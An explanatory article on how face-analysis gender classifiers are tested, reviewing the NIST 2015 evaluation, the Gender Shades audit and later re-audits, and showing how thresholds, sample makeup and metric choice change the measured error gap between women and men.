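# Gender classifier error rates as a measure of harm: how face-analysis systems perform on women's and men's faces

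## How a gender classifier works and how its errors are counted

A gender classifier is a program that labels the face in a photograph "female" or "male". It does not identify the person. Researchers have worked on gender classification for more than thirty years. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, FaceX and DeepVision AI among the companies that have built gender classifiers into the software they offer developers.

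*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2015), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four proposed uses for gender classifiers. An advertising screen could show different advertisements to women and men. A shop could count its female and male visitors and adjust its stock. Guards could monitor areas reserved for one gender. An agency could search a very large database of faces faster by comparing a photograph that scores as clearly female only with the women in it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends using its own classifier's labels for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of women among a social media platform's users, and advises against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. That advice seems to rule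 out monitoring the entrance to a women's locker room, which is one of NIST's examples.

People measure errors separately for women and men because a single accuracy figure can hide that one group gets most of the wrong labels. Tests since 2015 have mostly found more errors on women's faces, and since 2018 critics have cited the difference as evidence that face analysis harms people. Judging that claim requires knowing what the error rates measure.

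### One photograph, from camera to label

Suppose a camera in an advertising screen photographs a woman walking past. *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) divides the processing of her image into four steps: detection, pre-processing, feature extraction and classification.

The software first finds the region of the picture that contains a face and crops the picture to it. Amazon's commercial service, Rekognition, does this for up to 100 faces per image. According to *DetectFaces*, a page of AWS's developer documentation, the service returns the coordinates of a box around each face, the positions of landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, and any other attributes the customer has requested, such as gender. The box has its own confidence number, which is the likelihood that it contains a face "and not a different object such as a tree", as AWS's *FaceDetail* puts it. This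 number does not indicate whether the gender label is right. If the software finds no face, or cannot process the one it has found, it produces no label, and Ngan and Grother leave the picture out of their accuracy figures.

In pre-processing, the software resizes and straightens the face, evens out brightness and contrast, and removes the neck and background. It then turns the face into numbers, which engineers call features. Some older methods measure the positions of the landmarks relative to one another. Others use the brightness and texture of the skin and hair, pixel by pixel. Current systems usually replace these hand-designed measurements with features that a neural network learns from many labelled photographs. Nobody can say exactly which features carry the information about gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that hairstyle appears to play a crucial part even in systems that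 are supposed to analyse only the face, and they warn that a classifier relying on hair, make-up or clothing may do badly on people who do not follow the usual conventions.

The last step reduces the features to a single number, the score. NIST asked the developers in its test for a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means certainty that the person is male and 1 means certainty that the person is female. To turn the score into a label, the system compares it with a threshold. It labels faces that score at or above the threshold "female" and faces that score below it "male". The obvious threshold is 0.5, the middle of the scale.

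Suppose the woman in front of the screen scores 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels her "male" and she sees an advertisement meant for men. It would label the same score "female" if the threshold were 0.35.

Customers do not always see the score. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined three commercial classifiers in the spring of 2017. Microsoft's classifier and that of the Chinese company Face++ returned only a label, while IBM's also returned a number for its confidence in the label. All three vendors had chosen the threshold, and customers could not change it. Rekognition also returns a label with a confidence. In one sample response AWS publishes for developers, the label is "Male" and the confidence is 99.57 out of 100. Read as a probability, that confidence corresponds to a score of about 0.004 on NIST's scale.

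### Detection, analysis and recognition

Newspapers and even researchers often use "facial recognition" for everything that software does with faces. Three different tasks hide under the name.

Face detection determines whether and where a face appears in a picture. A phone camera that draws a square around each person's face before taking the shot is doing only detection.

Face analysis infers something about the face without establishing whose it is. Gender classification belongs here, and so does estimating a person's age.

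Face recognition deals with identity and takes two forms. One-to-one software compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, as when an employer checks a face against the personnel photo on file (AWS, *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*). One-to-many software compares one face with a collection, as when an office door opens for anyone whose face is in the company's database. Hanaoka (2025), in the NIST slides *FATE*, summarizes the two forms as "same person or not?" and "who? where? when?", and age estimation as "how old?".

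A face recognition system can wrongly match images of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two images of the same person (a false non-match). A gender classifier can make neither error, because it does not compare faces. An error rate for one task therefore cannot be used as an error rate for the other.

The tasks are hard to keep apart because publications group them differently. Krishnan counts detection and recognition as parts of facial analysis, while Quaresmini and Zanotti place gender classification inside face recognition. NIST published its 2015 test of gender classifiers under the title "Face Recognition Vendor Test". It has since split the programme into one series of tests for recognition and another for analysis, "to bring clarity", according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. The narrower sense of "face analysis", which excludes recognition, is more useful.

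### Counting the errors

Suppose someone tests a classifier on photographs of 100 women and 100 men. The tester knows, or has decided beforehand, who is a woman and who is a man. These answers are the ground truth, and each of the classifier's labels counts as right if it matches them and wrong if it doesn't. The results below are invented.

| | Labelled "female" | Labelled "male" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
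| Women | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Men | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 200 |

All the usual measures come out of these four inner cells.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False male rate | Share of women labelled male | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| False female rate | Share of men labelled female | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Recall for "female" | Share of women labelled female | 80 / 100 | 80% |
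| Recall for "male" | Share of men labelled male | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Precision of "female" | Share of "female" labels that are correct | 80 / 85 | 94.1% |
| Precision of "male" | Share of "male" labels that are correct | 95 / 115 | 82.6% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all labels that are correct | 175 / 200 | 87.5% |
| Error gap | Women's error rate minus men's | 20% − 5% | 15 percentage points |

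Recall and the false rates carry the same information, since a woman who does not get the label "female" gets the label "male". Ngan and Grother call recall for women "female accuracy" and recall for men "male accuracy". Their two error rates make the role of the threshold explicit. For a threshold T:

False male rate(T) = number of women who score below T / number of women

False female rate(T) = number of men who score T or higher / number of men

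Raising T can only increase the first rate and decrease the second, so the same classifier can have different error gaps at different thresholds.

Precision is how often a given label is correct. In the invented test, the classifier does worse on women, but its "female" labels are more reliable than its "male" labels because the 20 women it got wrong were all labelled "male", which lowers the precision of that label. Recall shows how well the classifier does on women, while precision is the measure needed by someone who has only the labels, such as a shop owner reading a count of visitors.

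Precision also depends on the proportions of women and men in the pictures. If the same classifier, with error rates of 20 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men, classifies 20 women and 180 men, it labels 16 of the women and 9 of the men female. The precision of "female" falls from 94.1 to 64 per cent, but overall accuracy rises from 87.5 to 93.5 per cent because a larger share of the faces are men's, on which the classifier makes fewer errors. The gap between the error rates is still 15 percentage points. Test collections can also be lopsided. Only 2,977 of the 13,233 photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used set of pictures of famous people, show women.

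Buolamwini and Gebru mix up these names in the best-known paper on the subject. They calculate their error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", the standard statistical term for precision. But they explain the high "true positive rate" for women by saying that a face predicted to be female is more likely to be correctly labelled than a face predicted to be male, which describes precision. The head counts behind their tables add up only if the two terms are swapped. Their error rates for women are therefore false male rates, the share of women labelled male, and can be compared with NIST's.

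A tester can fill in the same table for any subgroup, meaning people who share two or more attributes. If half of the 100 women in the invented test have darker skin and account for 16 of the 20 errors, the false male rate is 32 per cent for darker-skinned women and 8 per cent for lighter-skinned women. The 20 per cent rate for all women describes neither group. This is why Buolamwini and Gebru report results for all four combinations of gender and darker or lighter skin, not only for each attribute separately.

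### Gender as both the prediction and the protected attribute

Much of the research on fair algorithms developed around decisions such as loans and bail. A lender's software predicts whether an applicant will repay, not the applicant's gender. Gender is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which people should not be treated worse, and the auditor uses it afterwards to sort applicants into groups. In each group, the software can wrongly predict default for someone who would have repaid, or repayment for someone who then defaults. The auditor can compare how often either error occurs for women and for men.

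In gender classification, the predicted label and the protected attribute are both gender. Every error on a woman's face therefore labels her "male", and every error on a man's face labels him "female". The gap in error rates between women and men compares two different kinds of error, measured by the false male rate and the false female rate.

*FineFACE* (2024) describes tests of both sorts. One classifier predicts gender, with race and gender as the protected attributes. The others predict 13 attributes such as smiling, wearing a hat or having grey hair, with gender as the protected attribute. A smile detector can miss a smile or find one that is not there, and like the lender's software, it can make both kinds of error for each group.

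Two standard definitions of fairness are unsuitable when gender is both the protected attribute and the label being predicted. Demographic parity requires that a label be equally common in every group, so the software would have to call the same share of women and of men "female". The classifier in the invented test misses that by 75 percentage points (80 per cent against 5), and a flawless classifier would miss it by 100. The true label and the protected attribute are completely correlated here, but *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes that any correlation between them is enough for demographic parity to rule out a perfect classifier.

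The other definition, equalized odds, was meant to repair this. Write h(X) for the label, Y for the true answer and A for the protected attribute. Equalized odds requires, for every combination of the three,

P(h(X) = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(h(X) = ŷ | Y = y)

The equation means that, among people with the same true answer, the chance of each label must not depend on the group. For loans this is a demanding condition. But if A and Y are both gender, everybody whose true answer is "female" also belongs to the group of women, so the two sides of the equation are always equal. In the invented test, both sides are 80 per cent when the true answer and the label are "female". The condition would hold even if the classifier mislabelled every woman and no man.

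The remaining option is to compare accuracy directly. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) calls a classifier's departure from equal accuracy between groups the "error gap", and points out that equal accuracy, unlike demographic parity, allows for a perfect classifier. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) keeps the name "equalized odds" but computes the largest difference in accuracy between any two subgroups. The original definition of equalized odds becomes useful again when the protected attribute is something other than gender. For example, an auditor can compare how often darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women are misclassified as male, and those two rates can differ.

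## The tests that established the gap, 2015 to 2018

Three tests established that gender classifiers make more errors on women's faces than on men's. NIST published the first, which used visa photographs and mugshots, in 2015. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the second in 2017 on portraits of members of parliament and sorted the results by skin type as well as gender. Raji and Buolamwini ran the third in August 2018, using the same portraits to test newer versions of the same products and products from two more companies. They describe it in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

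### Nearly a million visa photographs and mugshots

From July 2012 to October 2013, NIST invited developers worldwide to submit gender classifiers, free of charge. Six organizations did: the companies Cognitec, Neurotechnology, NEC and Zhuhai-Yisheng, the research organization MITRE, and Tsinghua University. Some sent several versions, and Ngan and Grother report results for nine programs. They ran each program as delivered, without first training it on the test photographs. The academic studies they use for comparison allowed some training on the test collections, which probably makes a classifier look more accurate than it would be for a customer.

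The photographs came from two government collections: 587,680 mugshots that police forces had sent to the FBI, some dating from the 1960s, and 364,086 photographs of visa applicants. Most of the people face the camera in fairly even light, which makes the images easier to classify than those from a camera in a shop. Women appear in 472,762 of the 951,766 images.

| Classifier | Correct for women (%) | Correct for men (%) | Gap (points) |
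|---|---|---|---|
| NEC E32D | 95.6 | 97.5 | 1.9 |
| NEC E31D | 91.9 | 97.2 | 5.3 |
| NEC E30D | 91.0 | 97.3 | 6.3 |
| Cognitec B31D | 88.7 | 97.9 | 9.2 |
| Cognitec B30D | 88.8 | 97.6 | 8.8 |
| Neurotechnology C30D | 88.7 | 95.0 | 6.3 |
| MITRE K10D | 88.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 |
| Tsinghua F30D | 87.7 | 89.5 | 1.8 |
| Zhuhai-Yisheng P30D | 81.9 | 94.4 | 12.5 |

All nine did worse on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The two smallest gaps have little in common. NEC's best classifier mislabelled 4.4 per cent of the women and 2.5 per cent of the men. Tsinghua's mislabelled 12.3 and 10.5 per cent, so its gap is small only because it did badly on everybody. (MITRE's figures leave out about 15 per cent of the images, for which its program produced no label.)

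The products also differed more on women's faces than on men's. The error rates of NEC's best classifier and Cognitec's were almost the same on men's faces but about 7 percentage points apart on women's.

### Older women, young boys and Japanese men

Ngan and Grother also had the person's age for about 243,000 of the visa photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for three of the nine classifiers, with women before the slash and men after it.

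| Age | Women / men in the test | Cognitec B30D | NEC E32D | Zhuhai-Yisheng P30D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 11,141 / 11,442 | 77.0 / 82.8 | 68.0 / 72.1 | 93.6 / 16.3 |
| 11–20 | 11,067 / 10,859 | 92.9 / 92.2 | 94.7 / 90.7 | 91.4 / 81.9 |
| 21–30 | 32,966 / 36,786 | 97.3 / 97.9 | 97.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 95.9 |
| 31–40 | 21,848 / 27,185 | 96.0 / 99.0 | 97.0 / 98.9 | 92.6 / 96.9 |
| 41–50 | 16,330 / 18,145 | 92.2 / 99.4 | 96.4 / 98.8 | 87.2 / 97.3 |
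| 51–60 | 14,376 / 12,185 | 84.4 / 99.5 | 94.7 / 98.4 | 78.6 / 97.8 |
| 61–70 | 7,320 / 5,960 | 74.4 / 99.4 | 90.7 / 97.4 | 66.4 / 97.6 |
| 71–80 | 2,579 / 1,960 | 59.3 / 99.5 | 84.1 / 97.0 | 53.8 / 95.3 |
| 81–90 | 457 / 355 | 49.2 / 97.6 | 82.5 / 92.0 | 47.0 / 93.5 |

Cognitec's B30D classifier labelled 97.3 per cent of women in their twenties correctly, within a point of its result for men of that age. For people aged 81 to 90, it was correct for 97.6 per cent of men but only 49.2 per cent of women, about what random guessing would give. The oldest group is small, but the decline starts at much younger ages, and B30D mislabelled four in ten of the 2,579 women in their seventies. All nine classifiers lost accuracy on women past 50, and none showed a comparable decline for men.

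Ngan and Grother suggest that errors in particular age groups could explain the overall gap, and B30D's results support this. Women over 50 are about a fifth of the women in these photographs but account for nearly half of the errors on women. B30D's error rate was about 6.7 points higher for women than for men overall, but the difference was 2.5 points between ages 11 and 50 and about 21 points above 50. A single figure for the gap therefore depends heavily on how many older women the tester included.

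The pattern partly reverses below the age of 21. All nine classifiers did better on girls and women aged 11 to 20 than on boys and men of the same age. Among children up to 10, four classifiers labelled most boys female, and Zhuhai-Yisheng's classified only 16.3 per cent of boys correctly. These four did well on girls mainly because they labelled most children female. The other five did somewhat better on boys than on girls.

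Another exception among adults appeared when Ngan and Grother compared 14 groups of visa applicants aged 11 to 40, using the applicant's country as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. All nine classifiers mislabelled Japanese men more often than Japanese women. Neurotechnology's classifier correctly labelled 99.5 per cent of the Japanese women and 62.6 per cent of the Japanese men. Even for NEC's best classifier, the figures were 98.8 and 92.2 per cent. Eight of the nine also mislabelled Taiwanese men more often than Taiwanese women.

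Japan was not an isolated case for B30D, which did better on women than on men in eight of the 14 groups, including the Brazilian, Russian and Israeli ones, though usually by a small margin. This fits the age table, since much of the women's disadvantage disappears when everybody over 40 is left out. Ngan and Grother guess that hairstyles, facial hair and face shape may explain the results for East Asian men, but say their test does not determine causes.

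Ngan and Grother also measured the gender gap only in controlled photographs. On a public collection of group snapshots from the photo-sharing site Flickr, overall accuracy ranged from 68.7 per cent for the worst classifier to 90.4 per cent for the best, but they do not split these results by gender. For everyday photographs from two other public collections, they report average scores on a scale from 0 (male) to 1 (female). The average score from NEC's best classifier rose for men from 0.07 in the visa photographs and mugshots to 0.17 in the everyday photographs, but fell for women only from 0.88 to 0.85. Most of the other classifiers also gave less decisive scores for men in particular. The gap in visa photographs may therefore be a poor guide to the gap when a classifier is used in an advertising screen.

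### Parliamentarians from six countries

None of NIST's 14 groups came from Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru set out to correct that omission. They first examined two public collections of faces, IJB-A (a US government benchmark) and Adience (a benchmark for age and gender classification). People with lighter skin made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4 per cent of IJB-A and 7.4 per cent of Adience, so a classifier could mislabel every darker-skinned woman in Adience and still be more than 92 per cent accurate.

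Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures, and government websites publish their photographs under licences that allow reuse. To make it easier to find similar numbers of women and men, they picked countries that ranked high in the world for women's share of seats. They chose Rwanda (75 faces), Senegal (149) and South Africa (437) for darker skin, and Finland (197), Iceland (63) and Sweden (349) for lighter skin. Rwanda ranked first in the world.

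A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge how easily skin burns in the sun. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". They used only two groups because it is easy to be one type off when judging skin from a photograph. They chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and cover many shades of skin, and because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better.

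In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Microsoft and IBM had large market shares. They included Face++ to test whether a Chinese product would show a different pattern, since earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and the West each tend to work better on their own populations. The table gives error rates in per cent. The head counts were calculated from the published percentages.

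| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 567 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 703 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned people | 589 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 681 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
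| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

All three products had higher error rates on women than on men, by 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points, and the Chinese product had the largest gap. Error rates were by far the highest for darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3 per cent of the benchmark but accounted for 61.0 to 72.4 per cent of each product's errors. Among them, women with the darkest skin (type VI) were misclassified even more often, with error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 per cent in two of the products, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing (MIT News, 2018, *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*).

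The subgroups matter because the combined effect of darker skin and being a woman was larger than the sum of the two separate effects. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled no lighter-skinned men, 6.0 per cent of darker-skinned men and 1.7 per cent of lighter-skinned women. Adding the two effects gives an expected error rate of about 8 per cent for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8 per cent. The same calculation gives about 6 per cent for Face++ and 19 per cent for IBM, whose actual rates were 34.5 and 34.7 per cent. Face++ had almost the same error rate for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, but its rate for darker-skinned women was nearly six times its rate for lighter-skinned women.

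The gaps are larger than NIST's, but the products and photographs were different, so the increase does not show that gender classifiers got worse between 2013 and 2017. The people probably differed in age too. Buolamwini and Gebru did not sort the faces by age, but members of parliament tend to be middle-aged or older, and several of NIST's classifiers were already much worse on women at those ages.

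### One parliament's photographs

In the benchmark, 96.9 per cent of the members of the European parliaments had lighter skin, and 86.2 per cent of the members of the African ones had darker skin. Comparing darker with lighter faces therefore comes close to comparing African with European official portraits. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and steadier poses, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so the classifiers may have had trouble with the photographs rather than the faces.

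Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African portraits to rule this out. They had consistent poses and lighting, their resolution was comparable to that of the European ones, and they showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. The error rates, again in per cent:

| South African parliamentarians | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 33.1 |
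| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The error rates for darker-skinned women hardly changed. The classifiers misclassified a quarter to a third of these women but made few or no errors on everyone else in the same set of portraits, so differences between parliaments' photographs cannot explain the gap.

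Microsoft's classifier mislabelled about 19 darker-skinned men in the whole benchmark and none of those from South Africa. All 19 must therefore be among the other 126 darker-skinned men, most of them Senegalese or Rwandan, which makes an error rate of roughly 15 per cent. The rate for darker-skinned women outside South Africa works out at about 17 per cent, so Microsoft's gender gap among darker-skinned people there nearly disappears. IBM's classifier also had a much higher error rate for darker-skinned men outside South Africa (about 21 per cent) than inside it. Poorer photographs or darker skin could have caused these higher rates. The Senegalese members had the darkest skin on average, and the benchmark cannot separate the two effects. Buolamwini and Gebru conclude only that image quality does not fully account for the differences between subgroups, which seems as strong a conclusion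 as the data support.

The South African portraits also include only 27 lighter-skinned women, so finding no errors among them is weak evidence about that group. Using one country's portraits does not control for other differences between the people in them. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the classifiers' training photographs.

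### The same faces again, August 2018

By the summer of 2018, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had all released new versions. On 21 August, Raji and Buolamwini ran the parliamentary portraits through them, following the original procedure. They added Amazon, because police were using its face software, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to the first audit. These are the error rates in per cent for the whole benchmark and for the two subgroups furthest apart:

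| Product | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |

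The gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM's gap halved but was still 16.7 points. IBM had published a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5 per cent, by counting only labels with a confidence above 99 per cent. Most of the improvement was on women's faces, where error rates fell by 9.7 to 18.7 points, depending on the company. Men's error rates were already low. All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women.

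Amazon's overall error rate was 8.7 per cent, or about 110 errors, and some 85 of those were on the 271 darker-skinned women.

The table cannot show whether the three companies in the public audit improved faster than Amazon and Kairos, which were not in it, because nobody had measured those two on these faces in 2017. Amazon's error rate might have been 31 per cent for years, or it might have fallen from 50 per cent, faster than IBM's did. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot tell whether or how fast the two companies had improved. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the study does not prove that the audit caused the improvements, but it does show that large reductions in error were possible.

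Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News in February 2018 that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model was not specifically a response to the paper. The work would then have started around May or June 2017, about half a year before the companies received the results. But Puri also said that IBM had taken up the questions Buolamwini raised, "including her benchmark", so the audit probably influenced IBM's work without being the only reason for it.

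### Better classifiers or only better scores

Puri's remark points to another weakness of the re-test. A company that knows which faces a test will use can train its classifier on them, or on very similar ones, and so lower its error rate on the benchmark even if the classifier is no better on other women. Raji and Buolamwini say that no company had received the benchmark between the two tests. However, the 2018 paper named the six parliaments, whose portraits were on public websites, and IBM had built a replica for its own tests. A company could also fit its classifier to the benchmark unintentionally, by collecting official portraits from the web to make its training data more varied.

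In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), Qiu, Albiero and colleagues ran Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers on the parliamentary portraits and on more than 127,000 mugshot-style images. They added a classifier of their own, which they had not trained on the portraits. On the portraits, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 4.1 per cent for Microsoft's classifier, 3.3 per cent for Amazon's and 19.6 per cent for their own, which was similar to the commercial products of 2017. They raise the possibility that the companies had in effect trained on the benchmark.

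The mugshot results suggest that familiarity with the benchmark can explain only a small part of the improvement. Microsoft's error rate for African American women was 3.7 per cent, slightly lower than its rate for darker-skinned women in parliament. A classifier that had only memorized the portraits should have done much worse on new faces. Amazon's rate rose to 7.1 per cent on the mugshots. They do not seem to have been harder in general, since the researchers' own classifier did a little better on them (17.2 per cent), so Amazon may have gained something from familiarity with the benchmark. Its 7.1 per cent was still far below the 31.4 per cent of August 2018. VentureBeat reported that Amazon made what it called a "significant update" to its software in November 2018. Comparisons between the two sets of photographs are rough, because "darker-skinned" and "African American" are not the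 same group.

The gap persisted with the change to mugshots. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 3.7 per cent of African American women and 0.8 per cent of African American men, while Amazon's mislabelled 7.1 per cent of the women and 1.9 per cent of the men. Both had lower error rates for white people, but the rates were still higher for women than for men.

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues reported another test, run in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four subgroups. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroup was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. For Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, it was 19.10 points, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. This is weaker evidence than it seems that companies fix what others publicly test, because Clarifai, like Amazon and Kairos before it,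 had no earlier measurement to compare with. The photographs also came from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection that developers use for training (Qiu and colleagues did), so some of these faces may have been in the companies' training data too.

Raji and colleagues have a more telling comparison within the two audited companies, Microsoft and Amazon. On the same celebrity photographs, both still had subgroup gaps of about 29 points in estimating age, a task on which nobody had publicly audited them. Because the companies and faces are the same, this comparison doesn't require guessing how an unaudited company had performed earlier. But age estimation is the harder task, and overall accuracy was much lower, which leaves more room for a large gap with or without a public audit.

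## How thresholds, discarded images and small samples change the gap

The gaps in these tests can change even when the software stays the same. They depend on the threshold, which answers the testers count and who is in the photographs. They also depend on whether the gap is calculated by subtracting the men's error rate from the women's or by dividing one by the other.

### A door for women only

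Ngan and Grother describe a case in which the obvious threshold is a bad one. A camera covers the entrance to a women's locker room, and the software alerts an operator when it labels somebody male. If it labels a woman male, the operator has to check a false alert, or, if the software controls the door, the woman can't get in. If it labels a man female, he walks in unnoticed. Ngan and Grother consider that the more serious error, so they raise the threshold until the classifier labels only 1 per cent of men female. At that setting, NEC's best classifier labels 10 per cent of women male. The six other programs that returned a continuous score label between 13 and 31 per cent of women male.

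These results come from 218,525 photographs of people aged 11 to 90, which must be nearly the same visa photographs as in NIST's age table. Adding up that table's figures for those ages gives the error rates at the developers' built-in thresholds. The table below compares the two settings for one classifier from each company. Rates are in per cent, and gaps are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

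| Classifier | Women labelled male (built-in threshold) | Men labelled female (built-in threshold) | Gap | Women labelled male (when 1% of men are labelled female) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC E32D | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 10 | 9 |
| Cognitec B30D | 8.6 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 12 |
| Neurotechnology C30D | 4.6 | 8.1 | −3.5 | 25 | 24 |
| Zhuhai-Yisheng P30D | 12.5 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 31 | 30 |

NEC's gap quadruples. Neurotechnology's changes direction: at the built-in threshold its classifier made more errors on men in these photographs, and at the stricter one it makes far more on women. (Its gap of 6.3 points in NIST's full test comes from the remaining photographs, mostly mugshots, on which it did much worse on women.)

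Ngan and Grother also mistakenly describe the stricter setting as ensuring that 99 per cent of the people who enter are women. The setting admits 1 per cent of the men who try to enter, but the share of women among those admitted, called precision, also depends on how many women and men try. If 100 women and 900 men try, NEC's classifier admits 90 women and 9 men, so only 91 per cent of those admitted are women.

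All of these rates are for a single photograph. A camera at a door records many, which should reduce errors. In a separate test on mugshots, Ngan and Grother found that some programs made up to half as many errors when given four images of a person instead of one.

### The threshold at which the gap is zero

For any classifier with a continuous score, some threshold makes the false male rate and the false female rate equal. Write W(T) and M(T) for the shares of women and men who score below a threshold T. The false male rate is then W(T), the false female rate is 1 − M(T), and the gap is

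Gap(T) = W(T) − (1 − M(T)) = W(T) + M(T) − 1

If T lies below everybody's score, both shares are 0 and the gap is −1, or −100 percentage points, because the classifier labels everyone female, which is right for all women and wrong for all men. If T lies above everybody's score, both shares are 1 and the gap is +100 points. As T rises, W and M can only go up, so if the scores are continuous, the gap must pass through zero. Engineers call the error rate at that point the equal error rate. In a real test the gap moves in small steps, one person at a time, so the two error rates may still differ by a fraction of a point where they are closest. This argument doesn't apply to Tsinghua's and MITRE's programs, which gave NIST no continuous score.

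A classifier's equal error rate lies between its error rates for women and men at the built-in threshold. NEC's best classifier mislabelled 4.4 per cent of women and 2.2 per cent of men in the visa photographs. Lowering its threshold reduces the error rate for women and increases the rate for men, so the two must become equal between 2.2 and 4.4 per cent. For Cognitec's B30D, the range is 1.9 to 8.6 per cent.

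The overall gap between women and men depends partly on the threshold the vendor chooses. A company could bring the gap to zero without making its software better at recognizing women's faces, by lowering the threshold for labelling a face female so that more men are mislabelled. The equal error rate is a better measure of the classifier itself, because moving the threshold can't separate women and men whose scores overlap. Outsiders could not calculate it for Microsoft or Face++, two of the three products in the 2017 audit, because neither returned scores. Face++ mislabelled 21.3 per cent of the women and 0.7 per cent of the men. Because its errors fell so heavily on women, a lower threshold would probably have removed much of the gap, though nobody outside the company can say how many more men it would have mislabelled. Buolamwini and Gebru criticize vendors for fixing the threshold, because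 customers then cannot choose their own balance between the two errors.

### One threshold for several groups

A threshold that closes the gap between women and men overall can leave large gaps inside each group. Take an invented test with 100 younger women, 100 older women and 200 men, in which the older women tend to get lower scores:

| Threshold | Younger women labelled male | Older women labelled male | All women labelled male | Men labelled female | Gap between women and men |
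|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 30% | 17% | 3% | 14 points |
| 0.4 | 2% | 16% | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1% | 8% | 4.5% | 25% | −20.5 points |

At a threshold of 0.4, the classifier treats women and men equally by this measure, but it still mislabels older women eight times as often as younger women. Two groups of women have the same error rate at a given threshold only if the same share of each group scores below it. If one group scores lower across the whole scale, the error rates match only at extreme thresholds, where the classifier gives everyone the same label.

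Ngan and Grother suggest a way around this for age. The software would first estimate a person's age, then apply a lower threshold to people above a certain age. Cognitec's B30D looks like a good candidate because it mislabelled 40.7 per cent of women in their seventies but only 0.5 per cent of men in their seventies. A lower threshold for that age group would probably correct the labels of many women before it caused many men to be mislabelled.

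With one threshold for each age group, the developer could make women's and men's error rates equal within every group, but the shared rate would usually still differ from one age group to another. The method also depends on estimating age correctly. On the celebrity photographs that Raji and colleagues used in 2019, Amazon's software labelled gender correctly 99.75 per cent of the time but age only 58.4 per cent of the time. To apply the same method to skin colour or ethnicity, the software would first have to classify people by those traits.

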